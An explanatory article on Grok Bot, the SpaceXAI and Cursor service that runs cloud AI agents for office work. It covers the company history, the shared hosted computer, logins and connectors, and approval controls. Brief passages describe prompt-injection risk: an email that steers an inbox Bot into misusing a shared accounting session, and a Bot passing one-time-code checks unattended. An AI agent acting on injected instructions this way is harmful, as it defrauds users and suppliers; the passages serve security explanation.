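# Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's team of always-on AI agents

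## What is Grok Bot, and who makes it?

Grok Bot is software that gives its user a team of AI agents for office work. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, released it as a beta on 11 August 2026. SpaceXAI built it with Cursor, a company best known for its AI coding tool. Each agent, called a Bot, has a name, a role, its own conversation with the user, and a memory of earlier work. The user writes to a Bot from a phone or desktop app. The Bot works on a computer in the cloud, where it signs in to the user's existing apps and websites, and it reports back when it has finished or needs a decision.

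An ordinary chatbot only produces text, so it can write an email, but the user has to paste it into a mail program and send it. In SpaceXAI's launch announcement, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), an employee on the product side argues that most AI gets a user about 90% of the way, and that a Bot can do the rest because it leaves the work "where a human would put it, in the actual tool". The claim is promotional, but it does describe how the product is designed.

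### One job, from message to result

SpaceXAI's examples are each about a line long. In one, a sales Bot copies notes from call transcripts into the CRM (the sales team's customer database) and drafts follow-up messages. In more detail, that job would go roughly like this.

A salesperson finishes a call and messages the Bot, asking it to add the main points to the customer's record in the CRM and draft a reply. The Bot finds the transcript and picks out what the customer asked for. If Grok Bot has a direct link to that CRM, the Bot sends the update through it. Otherwise, it opens the CRM's website in a browser on its cloud computer and enters the notes on the customer's page. It then drafts the follow-up in the salesperson's mail account. If a step needs the salesperson's approval, the Bot stops and asks. When both tasks are done, it reports back in the chat. The salesperson can close the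 laptop after sending the first message, because none of the work happens on it.

### The basic concepts

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions as well as words. The model receives the task and a description of the current state, then chooses an action, such as opening a page. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which chooses again. This loop ends when the model judges the task finished or reaches a problem it cannot resolve alone. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work the same way, but mostly with program files and typed commands. InfoQ's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok Bot for Autonomous AI Agents* contrasts them with Grok Bot, whose agents work across business applications in general.

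The cloud computer is a *virtual machine*. A large server in a data centre sets aside part of its processor, memory and disk, and that part behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system and files. The virtual machine that a user's Bots work on is called the *hosted computer*. According to the second launch announcement, Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot*, it has a browser, a filesystem and a terminal (a window for typed commands), and it keeps files and logins between tasks. All of a user's Bots share one hosted computer, but each has its own screen.

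One way a Bot can reach an outside service is through an API, a set of commands that many services accept from other programs. A *connector* is a ready-made link of this kind to one service, such as Gmail or Slack. It lets the Bot request "the ten latest messages" and get them as data, without looking at a screen. *MCP*, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for these links. A company can write one adapter for its software, and any AI product that follows the standard can use it.

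The second way is *computer use*, in which the model receives a picture of the screen and replies with clicks and keystrokes. It needs no cooperation from the software's maker, so it is the only option for an old internal website or a supplier's portal that has no API. According to Cursor, Grok Bot at launch uses connectors and MCP where they exist and computer use everywhere else.

### Three names for one company

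Sources call Grok Bot's maker xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI, depending mostly on when they were written. xAI was Musk's AI company and developed the Grok chatbot. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and the unit's own news list dates the announcement to 2 February (SpaceXSI, 2026). The unit kept the xAI name until 6 July, a few weeks after SpaceX's stock market listing, when its X account posted "We are now @SpaceXAI" (Gizmodo, 2026). Its news list now uses the newest name, SpaceXSI.

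On 4 October 2026 a user on X asked Musk about renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, which would be the unit's third name, and he replied, "Yes, we will make that change." *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, links the change to President Donald Trump's campaign to replace the phrase "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that all United States documents would adopt the new term. Musk gave no date, and the unit's X account still had the old name when Reuters published the story.

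The company's news list used the new name by early November, within about a month of Musk's reply. The company also changed the name in older entries. One dated 6 May 2026, five months before Musk agreed to the name, reports that "SpaceXSI" signed a computing agreement with Anthropic. The name on a company page therefore doesn't reliably show when the company wrote it.

### How Cursor came into it

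Anysphere, which does business as Cursor, launched its AI coding assistant in 2023. By August 2026, much of the Fortune 500 used its tools, according to TNW's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*. SpaceXAI, by contrast, owned a great deal of computing power, but few businesses had adopted its products, and it had been through a series of job cuts and restructurings.

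Under a deal made in April 2026, Cursor began to lease computing capacity from SpaceXAI, the two companies agreed to train models together, and SpaceX got an option to buy Cursor. SpaceX could either invest $10 billion in Cursor or buy it for $60 billion later in the year, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). On 16 June, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor and pay entirely in shares, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) from Kirkland & Ellis, Cursor's law firm on the deal. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to the regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

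Grok Bot therefore launched three days before the two companies became one. InfoQ reverses the order, an understandable mistake because the companies had worked together for months and already behaved like a single firm. They were still separate at launch, however, which explains some of the product's oddities. Each company published its own launch announcement, with the same title. Two of the three subscriptions that included Grok Bot on the first day, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium, were Cursor's. Cursor also took bug reports on its own forum, where it pointed users to documentation on approvals, security and privacy.

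So a customer of SpaceXAI's Grok Bot can easily end up reading Cursor's pages. But xAI's own docs also gained a separate set of Grok Bot documentation on launch day, according to *xAI Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to the company's developer pages.

When the deal closed, Cursor described its history as a path from completing a programmer's next few lines to "building AI teammates that you can give real work to". Three days earlier, both launch announcements had described Grok Bot in nearly the same words. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *刚刚，Cursor彻底消失* (2026) ("Cursor has just vanished completely") that Cursor said its staff would now work inside SpaceXAI on Grok, Grok Build, Grok Bot, the Grok API and Cursor itself.

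The last item on that list has since been renamed. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Cursor's coding tool was now called Grok Build, a name SpaceXAI had used since May for a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The renaming put Cursor's editor and the terminal tool under one brand, and both now run on Cursor's agent harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) treats this as much more than a new label because the agent architecture also changed.

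Grok Build, for writing software, and Grok Bot, for general office work, remain different products but have become more similar. Agents in Grok Build can now open desktop applications to check their changes on screen, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). In sources written after November 2026, "Cursor" may mean the company, the old coding tool or a subscription plan.

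### From internal prototype to product

SpaceXAI says Grok Bot began as an internal prototype that "took off across the company". Staff made Bots for outbound sales, marketing campaigns, office operations and bug fixes, and the company then decided to sell it. SpaceXAI wrote that "we" built the prototype, but it is unclear whose staff that meant, because Cursor was still a separate firm at the time.

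The technology news site The Information published the first account of the project in July. Citing two people familiar with it, Kay reported in *Cursor Is Developing an AI Agent to Compete With Claude Cowork* that Cursor was making a general-purpose agent, code-named "Sand" internally. Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Development of Sand began after Cursor started leasing SpaceXAI's computing power in April. TNW's *Cursor is building a Claude Cowork rival* adds that Cursor started testing it internally in late June. Sand was meant to answer emails and texts, organise documents, handle spreadsheets and do some engineering work. It would have been Cursor's first product for people who do not program. Nobody had yet promised a public launch, and Cursor declined to comment when PYMNTS asked about the report for *Cursor Prepares Workplace Agent to Challenge Claude Cowork*.

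In early August, Cursor held an all-hands meeting about SpaceX's approaching takeover. Kay reported in *Cursor Maps Out Branding, Other Changes as SpaceX Acquisition Nears* that the Cursor name would probably disappear from new products and that Sand "could be branded as Grok Bot". Within days, a product called Grok Bot was on sale, with the same purpose that the July reports had described.

Sand very likely became Grok Bot, and Cursor's staff very likely did much of the early work, though the code name still comes only from The Information's unnamed sources. A prototype that entered testing in late June would have had about six weeks to "take off" before the public beta, which is tight but consistent. The SpaceXAI employees who describe in the launch post how far they have come to trust their Bots would therefore have been using them for only about six weeks.

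xAI's news list, which goes back to November 2023, has no entry for an earlier computer-controlling agent that Grok Bot could have grown out of. The closest entries are connectors for the Grok chatbot, from 6 May 2026, and Automations, from 16 July, a feature that runs a job on a schedule or when an email arrives. Both resemble parts of Grok Bot, but neither operates software through its screen. xAI may have worked on such an agent in-house without releasing it.

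Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant* called Grok Bot apparently the first product of the xAI and Cursor combination. That is true of applications, but the companies had already released a model together, Grok 4.5, which Cursor announced on 8 July as the first it had built "for more than software engineering". Grok 4.6 followed the day after Grok Bot's launch, with long-running agents as one of its stated aims. Constellation Research noted that SpaceXAI did not appear to have disclosed which models Grok Bot used.

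### Timeline

The beta ran on macOS, Windows, Linux and iOS from the first day, and an Android version was planned. Most of the later dates come from the company's news list.

- **11 August 2026:** SpaceXAI and Cursor release the beta to SuperGrok Heavy, Cursor Ultra and Cursor Teams Premium subscribers.
- **26 August 2026:** Access widens to SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and all Cursor Teams plans.
- **3 September 2026:** Grok Bot opens to enterprises, which until then could only join a waitlist.
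- **28 September 2026:** SpaceXAI introduces Team Bots, which several members of an organisation share.
- **2 November 2026:** Version 1.0 comes out.

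## Does each Bot have its own computer?

No, a user's personal Bots all share one hosted computer, although SpaceXAI has repeatedly claimed in its marketing that each Bot has its own. The shared computer matters to anyone who wants to keep one Bot away from another Bot's files and logins.

### Two answers from the same company

A user's Bots share one computer. Cursor said so in its launch-day post and told users to treat any login or file on that computer as available to all their Bots. Three weeks later, SpaceXAI claimed that each Bot has its own computer in two posts on the same day, xAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) and xAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026). Its product page, xAI's *Meet Grok Bot*, still made that claim after the product left beta in November. The documentation describes a shared computer, both in xAI's *Frequently asked questions* for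 users and in xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* for administrators.

| Date | Page | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August 2026 | SpaceXAI, launch post | "Bots have their own computer" |
| 11 August 2026 | Cursor, launch post | "Your Bots share one computer" |
| 3 September 2026 | xAI, enterprise post | "Each Bot runs on its own computer in the cloud" |
| 3 September 2026 | xAI, design essay | "Each Bot has its own computer" |
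| Undated, after the beta | xAI, product page | "Every Bot has its own computer" |
| 12 November 2026 | xAI, user FAQ | "Every Bot on your account uses one persistent cloud computer" |
| 12 November 2026 | xAI, administrators' guide | "One persistent Firecracker microVM per user" |

The documentation is almost certainly right. It is far more specific, and it gives customers security advice that would make no sense if each Bot had a separate machine. Nothing suggests that SpaceXAI changed the design in September and later changed it back. An older, undated edition of the administrators' guide, Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*, already describes one microVM per user. Even the enterprise post, further down, describes isolation between users, not between Bots. An overview page, Cursor's *Grok Bot*, contains both "Each Bot has a computer" and "Your Bots share one computer". The developer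 Flavio Copes also describes one machine per user in *A deep dive into Grok Bot*, but he links to the company's documentation for this, so his guide adds little independent evidence.

The design essay, in a section headed "Their computer, not yours", suggests that the marketing phrase came from a contrast with the user's own desktop. The designers tried keeping the hosted computer permanently in view beside the chat, but found that the more prominent it was, the more it encouraged users to supervise. They settled on a small status icon, a preview panel and a full-screen view for when a Bot needs help. They also gave the machine wallpaper that changes through the day, so that it would feel separate from the user's desktop. A Bot's computer is its "own" in the sense that it is separate from the user's laptop, but the user's other Bots can also reach it.

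### What is on the machine

The hosted computer is a small virtual machine (microVM) that runs on Firecracker, virtualisation software from Amazon Web Services. Each has its own kernel (the core of an operating system, which controls memory and devices), memory and virtual devices. Many cloud services separate programs with containers, which use fewer resources but share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose every program that uses it. With a microVM, an attacker who took over the kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine to reach another customer's computer. According to xAI's administrators' guide, one user cannot reach another user's computer.

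That barrier surrounds the user's whole machine, including all of the user's Bots. According to the same guide, Bots "isolate personalities and workspaces, not compute". Each Bot keeps its own role and conversation, but they share browser sessions, files and credentials for command-line tools.

The machine runs Debian-based Linux, according to xAI's *Connect to private networks*, and is in the United States, according to xAI's *Grok Bot security*. Besides the browser and terminal, it has a `/workspace` folder, where Bots should keep project files they will need again. As of 12 November 2026, an Enterprise setting, on by default, let Bots run commands as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine. Ordinary file permissions would therefore be a weak way to hide one Bot's folder from another.

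Separate screens let several Bots use websites and desktop programs at once. Each Bot can run only one computer-use task at a time, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. A sales Bot filling in a CRM form can't also click through a travel site, but an office Bot can do that meanwhile on its own screen. A second computer-use task for the sales Bot may have to wait until the first finishes, unless the user redirects the Bot. Work that doesn't need the screen, such as requests through connectors, can run in parallel across Bots. The user can open a preview to watch the clicks and typing, and closing it doesn't stop the work.

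Amazon Web Services uses the same technology differently. Its AgentCore Runtime, a service for running AI agents, gives every session a new microVM, according to Brooker (2025), an engineer at the company. A session can last up to eight hours, and AgentCore destroys the machine when it ends. This leaves nothing on the machine for a later session to misuse, but an agent that needs a file or login again has to get it from somewhere else. Grok Bot keeps the machine, so its Bots can resume old work and use each other's results.

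### One login, two Bots

Suppose a user has a finance Bot and an inbox Bot. The user signs the finance Bot in to an accounting site through the browser on the hosted computer (the next section explains logins). The browser stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the signed-in session on later visits. Both Bots use the same cookies, so when a supplier writes the next morning about an unpaid invoice, the inbox Bot can open the accounting site without signing in again.

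The inbox Bot can look up the payment date and draft a reply without asking the user to log in again. If the supplier wants a full statement, the finance Bot can save one in `/workspace` for the inbox Bot to pick up, so the user doesn't have to transfer the file between them.

But the inbox Bot can now do anything that the accounting login allows, which might include changing a supplier's bank details. It also reads messages from strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. An attacker who steered the inbox Bot could use a session that the user had opened for a different Bot. Auto Review might stop the harmful action, but nothing about the machine would prevent it.

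The user could tell the inbox Bot to stay out of the accounts, which is worth doing but relies on the model following the instruction. A connector to the accounting service wouldn't separate the two Bots either, because every Bot on the user's account can use it, even though its login token stays on Cursor's servers and not on the hosted computer.

Deleting the finance Bot wouldn't close the session either, because deletion leaves the computer's files and browser sessions in place, according to xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on 23 November 2026. The user has to sign out of the site on the hosted computer and remove any sensitive files from `/workspace`. If the Bot used a connector that nobody needs any more, the user should uninstall the connector and revoke its access in the outside service.

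The documentation is blunt about all this: "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Where a job needs its own computer and credentials, the remedy in xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* is to give it its own Cursor user. In the example, the finance Bot would belong to a second user and would work on a second microVM. The inbox Bot could no longer reach the accounting session, but it could no longer pick up the statement from `/workspace` either. (Team Bots follow different rules, and in shared Slack channels a Team Bot does use a computer of its own.)

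Setting up a second user is a lot of trouble for someone who only wants help with email and expenses. It is simpler to sign in with an account that has fewer rights, such as a read-only accounting login. All the Bots could still use that login, but none could change a payment with it. Copes recommends dedicated accounts with the smallest possible role, but notes that they limit damage only inside the service they belong to.

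### What lasts, and what can disappear

The computer hibernates when idle, but its files and logins stay on a durable disk. Grok Bot stores conversations elsewhere, so a command that wiped the machine's files would leave the chats intact. It also keeps a copy of synced files and restores them when the computer reopens, so accidentally deleted files usually come back.

Rebuilding the machine is riskier. A user may do this to install a new version or repair a computer that has stopped responding. Cursor's *Grok Bot computer* describes two kinds of update and two kinds of repair, all of which keep the Bots, files and logins that Grok Bot has already saved.

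| Action | What it does | What the user can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Software update | Refreshes Grok Bot's software on the existing computer | Nothing |
| Computer update | Replaces the whole computer with the latest version | Installed apps and packages |
| Recover | Saves what it can, then builds a new computer from the saved data | Installed apps and packages, and sometimes very recent changes |
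| Reset | Builds a new computer from the last saved data | The same as with Recover |

Recent changes can be lost if Grok Bot can't reach the old computer to save them first. An update won't run unless the files are backed up, but Recover and Reset will, and both interrupt any work in progress. Cursor advises users to wait and retry, then restart the app, then install any available update before trying either one. The two differ little in practice, but it recommends leaving Reset until last. Repeated resets can make things worse by interrupting an unfinished restore.

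Some project files are lost in a rebuild even when Grok Bot can reach the computer. It doesn't save `node_modules` folders or Python virtual environments, which hold the code libraries a software project depends on. A Bot can download these again, but a routine that needs them may fail until it does. xAI also considers temporary folders and unsaved work inside an application replaceable.

Sign-in sessions can still drop when Grok Bot recreates the computer, according to xAI's security FAQ, so users may have to sign in to company tools again after an update. In August 2026, a user reported in a Cursor forum post, *Computer refresh wipes WhatsApp linked-device session in Grok Bot*, that a refresh had removed a WhatsApp connection but kept the Google login in Chrome. The lost session belonged to a command-line WhatsApp tool, and the user hadn't checked whether a WhatsApp login in the browser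 would also be lost. This is one person's report, but it fits the documentation, which promises to preserve only "supported" sign-ins.

Recovery can also fail. When Gideon_H_Guna_e reported one such case in *"Can't reach your computer", failed recovery*, Cursor's staff told the user not to try Recover or Reset again because the computer needed attention from Cursor's side. They added that the user's Bots, files and chats were still in storage. The user couldn't repair the machine alone, however, and as of 23 November 2026, customers also can't restore an individual computer to an earlier point in time. Copes suggests using the machine as a managed workstation and copying finished work to a permanent location, such as a document store or a CRM. That seems wise for anything important.

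### When work or traffic goes elsewhere

Besides working on the hosted computer, a Bot can run commands on the user's own machine, send its web traffic through that machine, or pass a coding task to another computer in the cloud. The settings for the first two are next to each other in the app and are easy to confuse.

Through the Grok Bot desktop app, Bots can also run commands on the user's own machine, which is called local execution. A Bot can then read files on a laptop and move them to or from the hosted computer. As of 23 November 2026, the default was to ask every time and show the exact command on the approval card. The first request also offers "Always allow" and "Never", and either answer applies to every Bot on the account, not just the one that asked. This setting is separate from Auto Review, which governs work on the hosted computer, so users who choose "Always allow" shouldn't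 count on Auto Review to catch a bad command on their laptop. xAI recommends "Never" unless a Bot has a specific reason to work on local files.

Routing web traffic through the desktop lets the Bot browse from the user's own IP address. Without it, hosted computers reach the internet through a set of addresses that all Grok Bot customers share, and some websites block traffic from data centres. With routing on, the Bot's browser still runs in the cloud, but its requests leave through the user's connection. Routing doesn't give the Bot permission to run commands on the laptop. Private and VPN addresses are blocked unless the organisation has allowed them, so routing doesn't open the office network by default.

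Routing works only while the desktop app is open, according to xAI's *Troubleshooting*, updated on 19 November 2026. A job that depends on it loses one of the main advantages of a cloud computer, being able to close the laptop and leave. The setting covers the Bot's browser. If an outside service is refusing calls from a script, the suggested fix is local execution, which runs the script on the desktop.

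Cloud Agents, Cursor's coding agents, work on separate computers. A Bot that has reproduced a bug in the browser could hand the repair to a Cloud Agent and carry on with other work. For teams, this delegation was on by default as of 12 November 2026, though administrators could switch it off. Separate network settings also apply to Cloud Agents. If a company has installed software on its hosted computers to reach an internal database, a Cloud Agent can't use that connection and needs its access set up separately.

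## How does a Bot sign in to apps and work in them?

A Bot normally acts under the user's own account, whether it reaches a service through a connector or through computer use. The method affects how much the Bot can do in that account and which of a company's security rules apply to it.

### Two routes into Google Calendar

A Bot can reach Google Calendar both ways. To set up the connector, the user opens "Connect apps" in Grok Bot, adds Google Calendar and signs in on Google's own page. Google then issues an OAuth token, a revocable pass that lets another program use the account without the password. xAI says Cursor keeps this token on its servers. To create a meeting, the Bot sends a request with the title, time and guests, which Cursor's servers pass to Google. The model receives only the result.

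Without the connector, the Bot opens Google Calendar in the browser on the hosted computer. It has to find the right button, fill in each box and check that the event has saved. It can misread the page at any step, and Google can change the layout at any time. xAI says connectors are more reliable than clicking through a website, which is very plausible, but xAI gives no success rates for either method.

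However, the browser can reach more of the service. As of 12 November 2026, the connector could read calendars, create and update events, check free time and answer invitations. It couldn't change Google Meet settings, such as the waiting room, or add a Zoom link through Google's Zoom add-on. A Bot in the browser gets the same page a person would, so it should be able to change the Meet settings there. xAI recommends the browser when the connector lacks a feature that the website has.

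The connector also has narrower permissions than a browser session. It can't do anything the user's account can't, and it can't change who else has access to a calendar or file. A browser session has all the account's rights, including sharing the calendar with a stranger. Signing in to Google in the browser also gives the Bot access to Gmail and Drive, which have separate connectors. The connector is therefore safer and more reliable for routine scheduling.

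Grok Bot is designed to prefer connectors. When a Bot reaches the login page of a service that has one, it uses the connector or offers the user a card to set it up. Connectors vary a lot in what they cover. The Gmail connector handles one mailbox at a time, while Notion's can hold several accounts. The connector for Microsoft Power BI, a tool for business reports, is read-only. Users can also add a custom connector by giving the address of an MCP server or a command that starts one on the hosted computer.

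### Signing in through the browser

Suppose a Bot needs an invoice from a supplier's portal that has no connector. As of November 2026, it would try to sign in like this:

1. **Vault.** The Bot looks for a login in Vault, Grok Bot's own store for passwords, payment cards and contact details. If it finds one, Grok Bot fills it in.
2. **Password manager.** If Vault has no login for the site, the Bot asks a password manager that the user has connected, such as 1Password.
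3. **Secure Form.** If that fails too, the Bot sends the user a form in the chat. Grok Bot puts what the user types straight into the login page.
4. **Takeover.** If a form can't complete the step, the Bot hands the hosted computer to the user.

The browser then stays signed in, so the Bot can usually skip all this next time (and so can the user's other Bots).

Some portals also email a one-time code. According to Cursor's *Work with Grok Bot*, the Bot can look for the code in its own inbox or in the user's Gmail or Outlook, if the user has connected them. This saves the user an interruption but weakens the check. Sites send codes to keep out anyone with a stolen password, and a Bot with access to both the saved login and the mailbox can pass both checks with nobody present.

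Earlier in the beta, users had to do more of this themselves. An edition of xAI's security FAQ from about September 2026 told companies that Grok Bot handed "login, two-factor, and payment steps" to the user. By November, users took over only as a last resort.

A Bot can also sign in with logins the user keeps in 1Password. 1Password (2026) announced a service for AI agents on 22 October and named Grok Bot among the products it was working with. When a Bot needs a login, it sends the user a card naming the website. The user opens 1Password, chooses which logins to share and approves the request, and 1Password fills in the page. The Bot can use that login again in later chats. In mid-November the integration was still reaching users gradually and worked only with personal and family accounts. It couldn't use logins from shared vaults, such as those a team or family might have.

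Takeover is for steps that need a person or a particular device. These include a CAPTCHA (a test to block automated programs), a QR code, and single sign-on, where one company login opens many applications. The user chooses "Take over", completes only the blocked step, chooses "I'm done" and tells the Bot to continue.

A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic key, which a phone or laptop often stores and unlocks with a fingerprint or face scan. According to xAI, passkeys saved on the user's own devices don't work on the hosted computer, so even during a takeover the user needs another sign-in method, such as a password and a code. On macOS and Windows, the user can instead plug a hardware security key into the desktop and approve each use.

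### What the model can see

Vault and Secure Forms keep passwords away from the language model. The model can detect that Vault has a login for a site and request that Grok Bot use it, but other software enters the password. The table shows how this works as of 23 November 2026, according to xAI.

| Information | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|
| Password saved in Vault | No, only that a login exists |
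| Anything typed into a Secure Form | No |
| API key entered in the masked secret card | No |
| Connector token | No, only the results of its requests |
| Contact details saved in Vault | Yes |
| Number and security code of a card saved in Vault | Yes, in chats in the Grok Bot app |

The last row contradicts xAI's older security FAQ, where companies could still read on 12 November that Grok Bot fills in saved cards without showing them to the model. The later description is probably right, because it is more specific and explains that the Bot needs the card details to type them at checkout. Users who don't want the model to have a card's details can leave that card out of Vault.

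The model can also read anything the user writes in the ordinary chat, so passwords and codes don't belong there. API keys have their own masked card for the same reason.

Hiding a password from the model prevents the model from leaking it, but doesn't limit what the Bot can do after signing in. An attacker who misled the Bot with a prompt injection might be able to misuse the account without the password.

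### Whose account is it?

A Bot acts as the person who signed it in and has no account of its own in the services it uses. If a salesperson's Bot posts in Slack through the connector, the message appears under the salesperson's name, and the Bot can post only in channels where the salesperson can.

This means a Bot can't open a file that its user can't open, and the company doesn't have to create and manage separate machine accounts. If an employee leaves, disabling their company login also ends the browser sessions that depend on it.

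It also makes it harder to tell who did what. xAI tells companies that every action "stays attributable to a named member". That identifies the responsible person, but a CRM's history could show the same name whether the salesperson or the Bot changed a record.

A Bot's web traffic normally comes from Grok Bot's shared network addresses, which xAI tells companies to treat as a sign of Grok Bot. An administrator who can see the address behind a change could therefore often tell that a Bot made it, unless the user routes the Bot's traffic through their own desktop.

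Enterprise customers can also switch on Action Recording, which was off by default as of 12 November. It logs connector requests, the pages a Bot opens, and the length of each computer-use session, but not screenshots, clicks or typed text, according to xAI. An investigator could establish that a Bot had a customer's page open when that customer's record changed, but would have to infer what the Bot did there.

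Anthropic chose the opposite design for Claude Tag, an agent that a whole team shares. According to Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, the agent has its own account in each system and posts in Slack as the Claude app. Colleagues can see which messages came from the agent, but an administrator has to decide what its accounts may do.

xAI names one exception to Grok Bot's rule: connectors that a team manages may use a team account or a service account, which belongs to a piece of software and not to a person. A Bot could then have access that its user lacks.

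The Allow Shared Logins setting has a similar effect on Team Bots. It lets a Bot's Manager (a member with rights to run it) share a personal app login. Everyone who uses the Bot then acts through the Manager's account, so the app would record a colleague's edit under the Manager's name. The setting was off by default as of 12 November, and xAI recommends leaving it off unless a team specifically needs it.

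A user's Bots can also have an email address, which all of the user's personal Bots share. A Bot can use the address to sign up for services, and would then be using an account opened in its own name.

### Where access fails

**Sessions expire.** Many websites sign users out after a while or require another security check before a sensitive action, so the user may have to take over from the Bot again. Connectors can also lose access. Stripe, a payments company, ends every connection a fixed time after sign-in, no matter how often the Bot uses it. Google may end access after a password change or a security alert.

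**Some websites block cloud computers.** *Grok Bot agent computer blocked by Cloudflare/hCaptcha on Suno; Create often silent-fails* (Ekius, 2026) describes a case from the day after launch, when a user wanted a Bot to make songs on Suno, a music generator with no connector. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, asked for proof that the visitor was human. The user took over, passed the test and handed control back, but the button to create a song often did nothing and gave no error.

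Cursor's staff replied that a site can limit its clearance to one session or network and then flag the Bot again. They said heavily protected sites "will stay unreliable" for Bots working alone, even after a person solves the test. Another user answered that they couldn't get past Cloudflare even by hand, and called the computer useless in its current state. That overstates the problem, since many sites have no such barrier, but takeover clearly doesn't solve every CAPTCHA problem. Routing traffic through the user's desktop may help.

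**A company's administrators may need to allow a connector in two places.** The Cursor administrator can block it in Grok Bot, and the Google or Microsoft administrator can refuse the connection in Google or Microsoft. Google lists the product as "Grok", so an administrator who searches for "Cursor" may not find it. If Google reports that an administrator needs to review Grok, trying again or changing browsers won't help.

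Many companies accept logins only from devices they manage, which blocks browser sign-ins from the hosted computer, an unmanaged Linux machine. xAI's *Configure identity and access* advises administrators to write a narrow exception for this computer that still requires a password and a second factor. Connectors don't need the exception, because connecting one doesn't go through the hosted computer.

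Blocking one route can therefore leave the other open. An employee whose Bot can't sign in to a company application in the browser might still be able to use a connector. Blocking the Slack connector doesn't stop a Bot from opening Slack's website. Blocking both routes requires network controls that only Enterprise customers have.

**Some connectors have known faults.** As of 12 November, connecting Zoom from the Grok Bot desktop app failed with error 4700, and xAI had no workaround. SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, failed to connect if an administrator chose permissions for the whole application. It connected if each member signed in separately, which also limited each member's Bots to the sites that member could already open.

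### Which model does the work?

Grok Bot chooses a language model for each request, and the user can't change the choice. It may use an in-house model or one from another company. As of 12 November, the app had no model picker and didn't show which model had answered, according to xAI. Bills and usage pages record only "Grok Bot usage".

The documentation doesn't list the models Grok Bot uses, but it mentions Opus 5.5 in a note that the user's price per token stays the same when Grok Bot picks that model. Anthropic makes Claude Opus 5.5, so Grok Bot very likely sends some of its work to a competitor's model. It's unclear which tasks, or how many. Grok 4.6 is an obvious candidate for the rest because long-running agents were one of its stated aims, but the documentation doesn't confirm this.

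According to the documentation, Grok Bot picks whichever model is most likely to give the best result. But if a Bot completes a form correctly on Monday and gets it wrong on Tuesday, the user can't tell whether the model changed, and can't switch back to Monday's model.

Companies have less control over which models are used in Grok Bot than in Cursor's coding tools, because a team's list of permitted models doesn't apply to Grok Bot. The only published limit is Cursor's list of sub-processors, the outside companies that may handle customer data. A company whose contracts rule out a particular AI provider has to raise that with Cursor before turning on Grok Bot.

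## When does a Bot stop and ask a person?

Most of a Bot's actions run without approval. A Bot stops if the user has told it to, if a saved rule requires it, or if Auto Review flags the action for a person to check. Auto Review is a separate AI model that checks a proposed action before the Bot carries it out. It can allow the action, send it to the user for approval, or refuse it. As of 23 November 2026, it was on by default. According to xAI, it covered terminal commands, connector requests, computer use, changes to routines (jobs that start on a schedule or after an event), and work that a Bot hands to other agents.

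### One budget change, step by step

In an example from xAI, a user asks a Bot to reconcile a marketing campaign's data and draft a budget change. The user tells the Bot not to change the campaign or write to the advertising agency, and to ask for approval after showing the current budget, the proposed one and the expected effect. Suppose the budget is $200 a day, and the spending figures are in both the advertising platform and the agency's spreadsheet.

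The Bot opens both and compares the figures. Auto Review checks these steps but would probably not interrupt them, because reading the figures is plainly part of what the user asked for. The Bot then recommends $260 a day, gives its reasons in the chat, and stops.

The Bot stops there because the user told it to. xAI calls a limit in the request the strongest boundary, which is slightly odd, because the limit depends on the Bot's model following it. But Auto Review also considers the user's messages, so a second model could stop the Bot if it tried to change the budget anyway.

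The user replies that $260 is fine. The Bot opens the campaign's settings, types the new figure and is about to save it. Auto Review might let this run, since the user just agreed to it, or it might put an approval card in the chat showing the proposed operation and its details. The card gives the user a last chance to notice a mistake, such as a figure of $2,600 or the wrong campaign.

A user who always wants that last check can add custom rules. Each rule has two fields, and the rules for this job might look like this:

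| When Grok Bot wants to: | It should: |
|---|---|
| change the budget of an advertising campaign | Ask first |
| send a message to our advertising agency | Ask first |

The rules still apply after the job ends. The user could instead tell the Bot in chat to always ask before changing a budget, and the Bot would store that in its memory. But SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots* advises users to back safety limits with approvals and rules rather than rely on memory alone.

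Approval applies only to the action on the card. If the Bot has already changed another campaign by mistake, denying this card won't undo that change.

### Answering the card

As of 23 November, a typical card offered three answers.

| Answer | What the Bot does now | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Allow once | Carries out the action | Auto Review checks similar actions as before |
| Always allow | Carries out the action | Grok Bot saves a rule that lets similar actions run without a card |
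| Deny | Doesn't carry out the action | The Bot won't try it or ask about it again until the user sends another message |

Some cards have other labels, such as "Allow" and "Skip" on a card for a terminal command. A card may also show a warning that an action is irreversible, changes security settings or shares data outside the chat.

Deny lasts only until the user's next message. Custom rules can't permanently ban an action either, because their only options are "Ask first" and "Allow automatically". The closest a user can get is to set an "Ask first" rule and deny the action each time the Bot asks.

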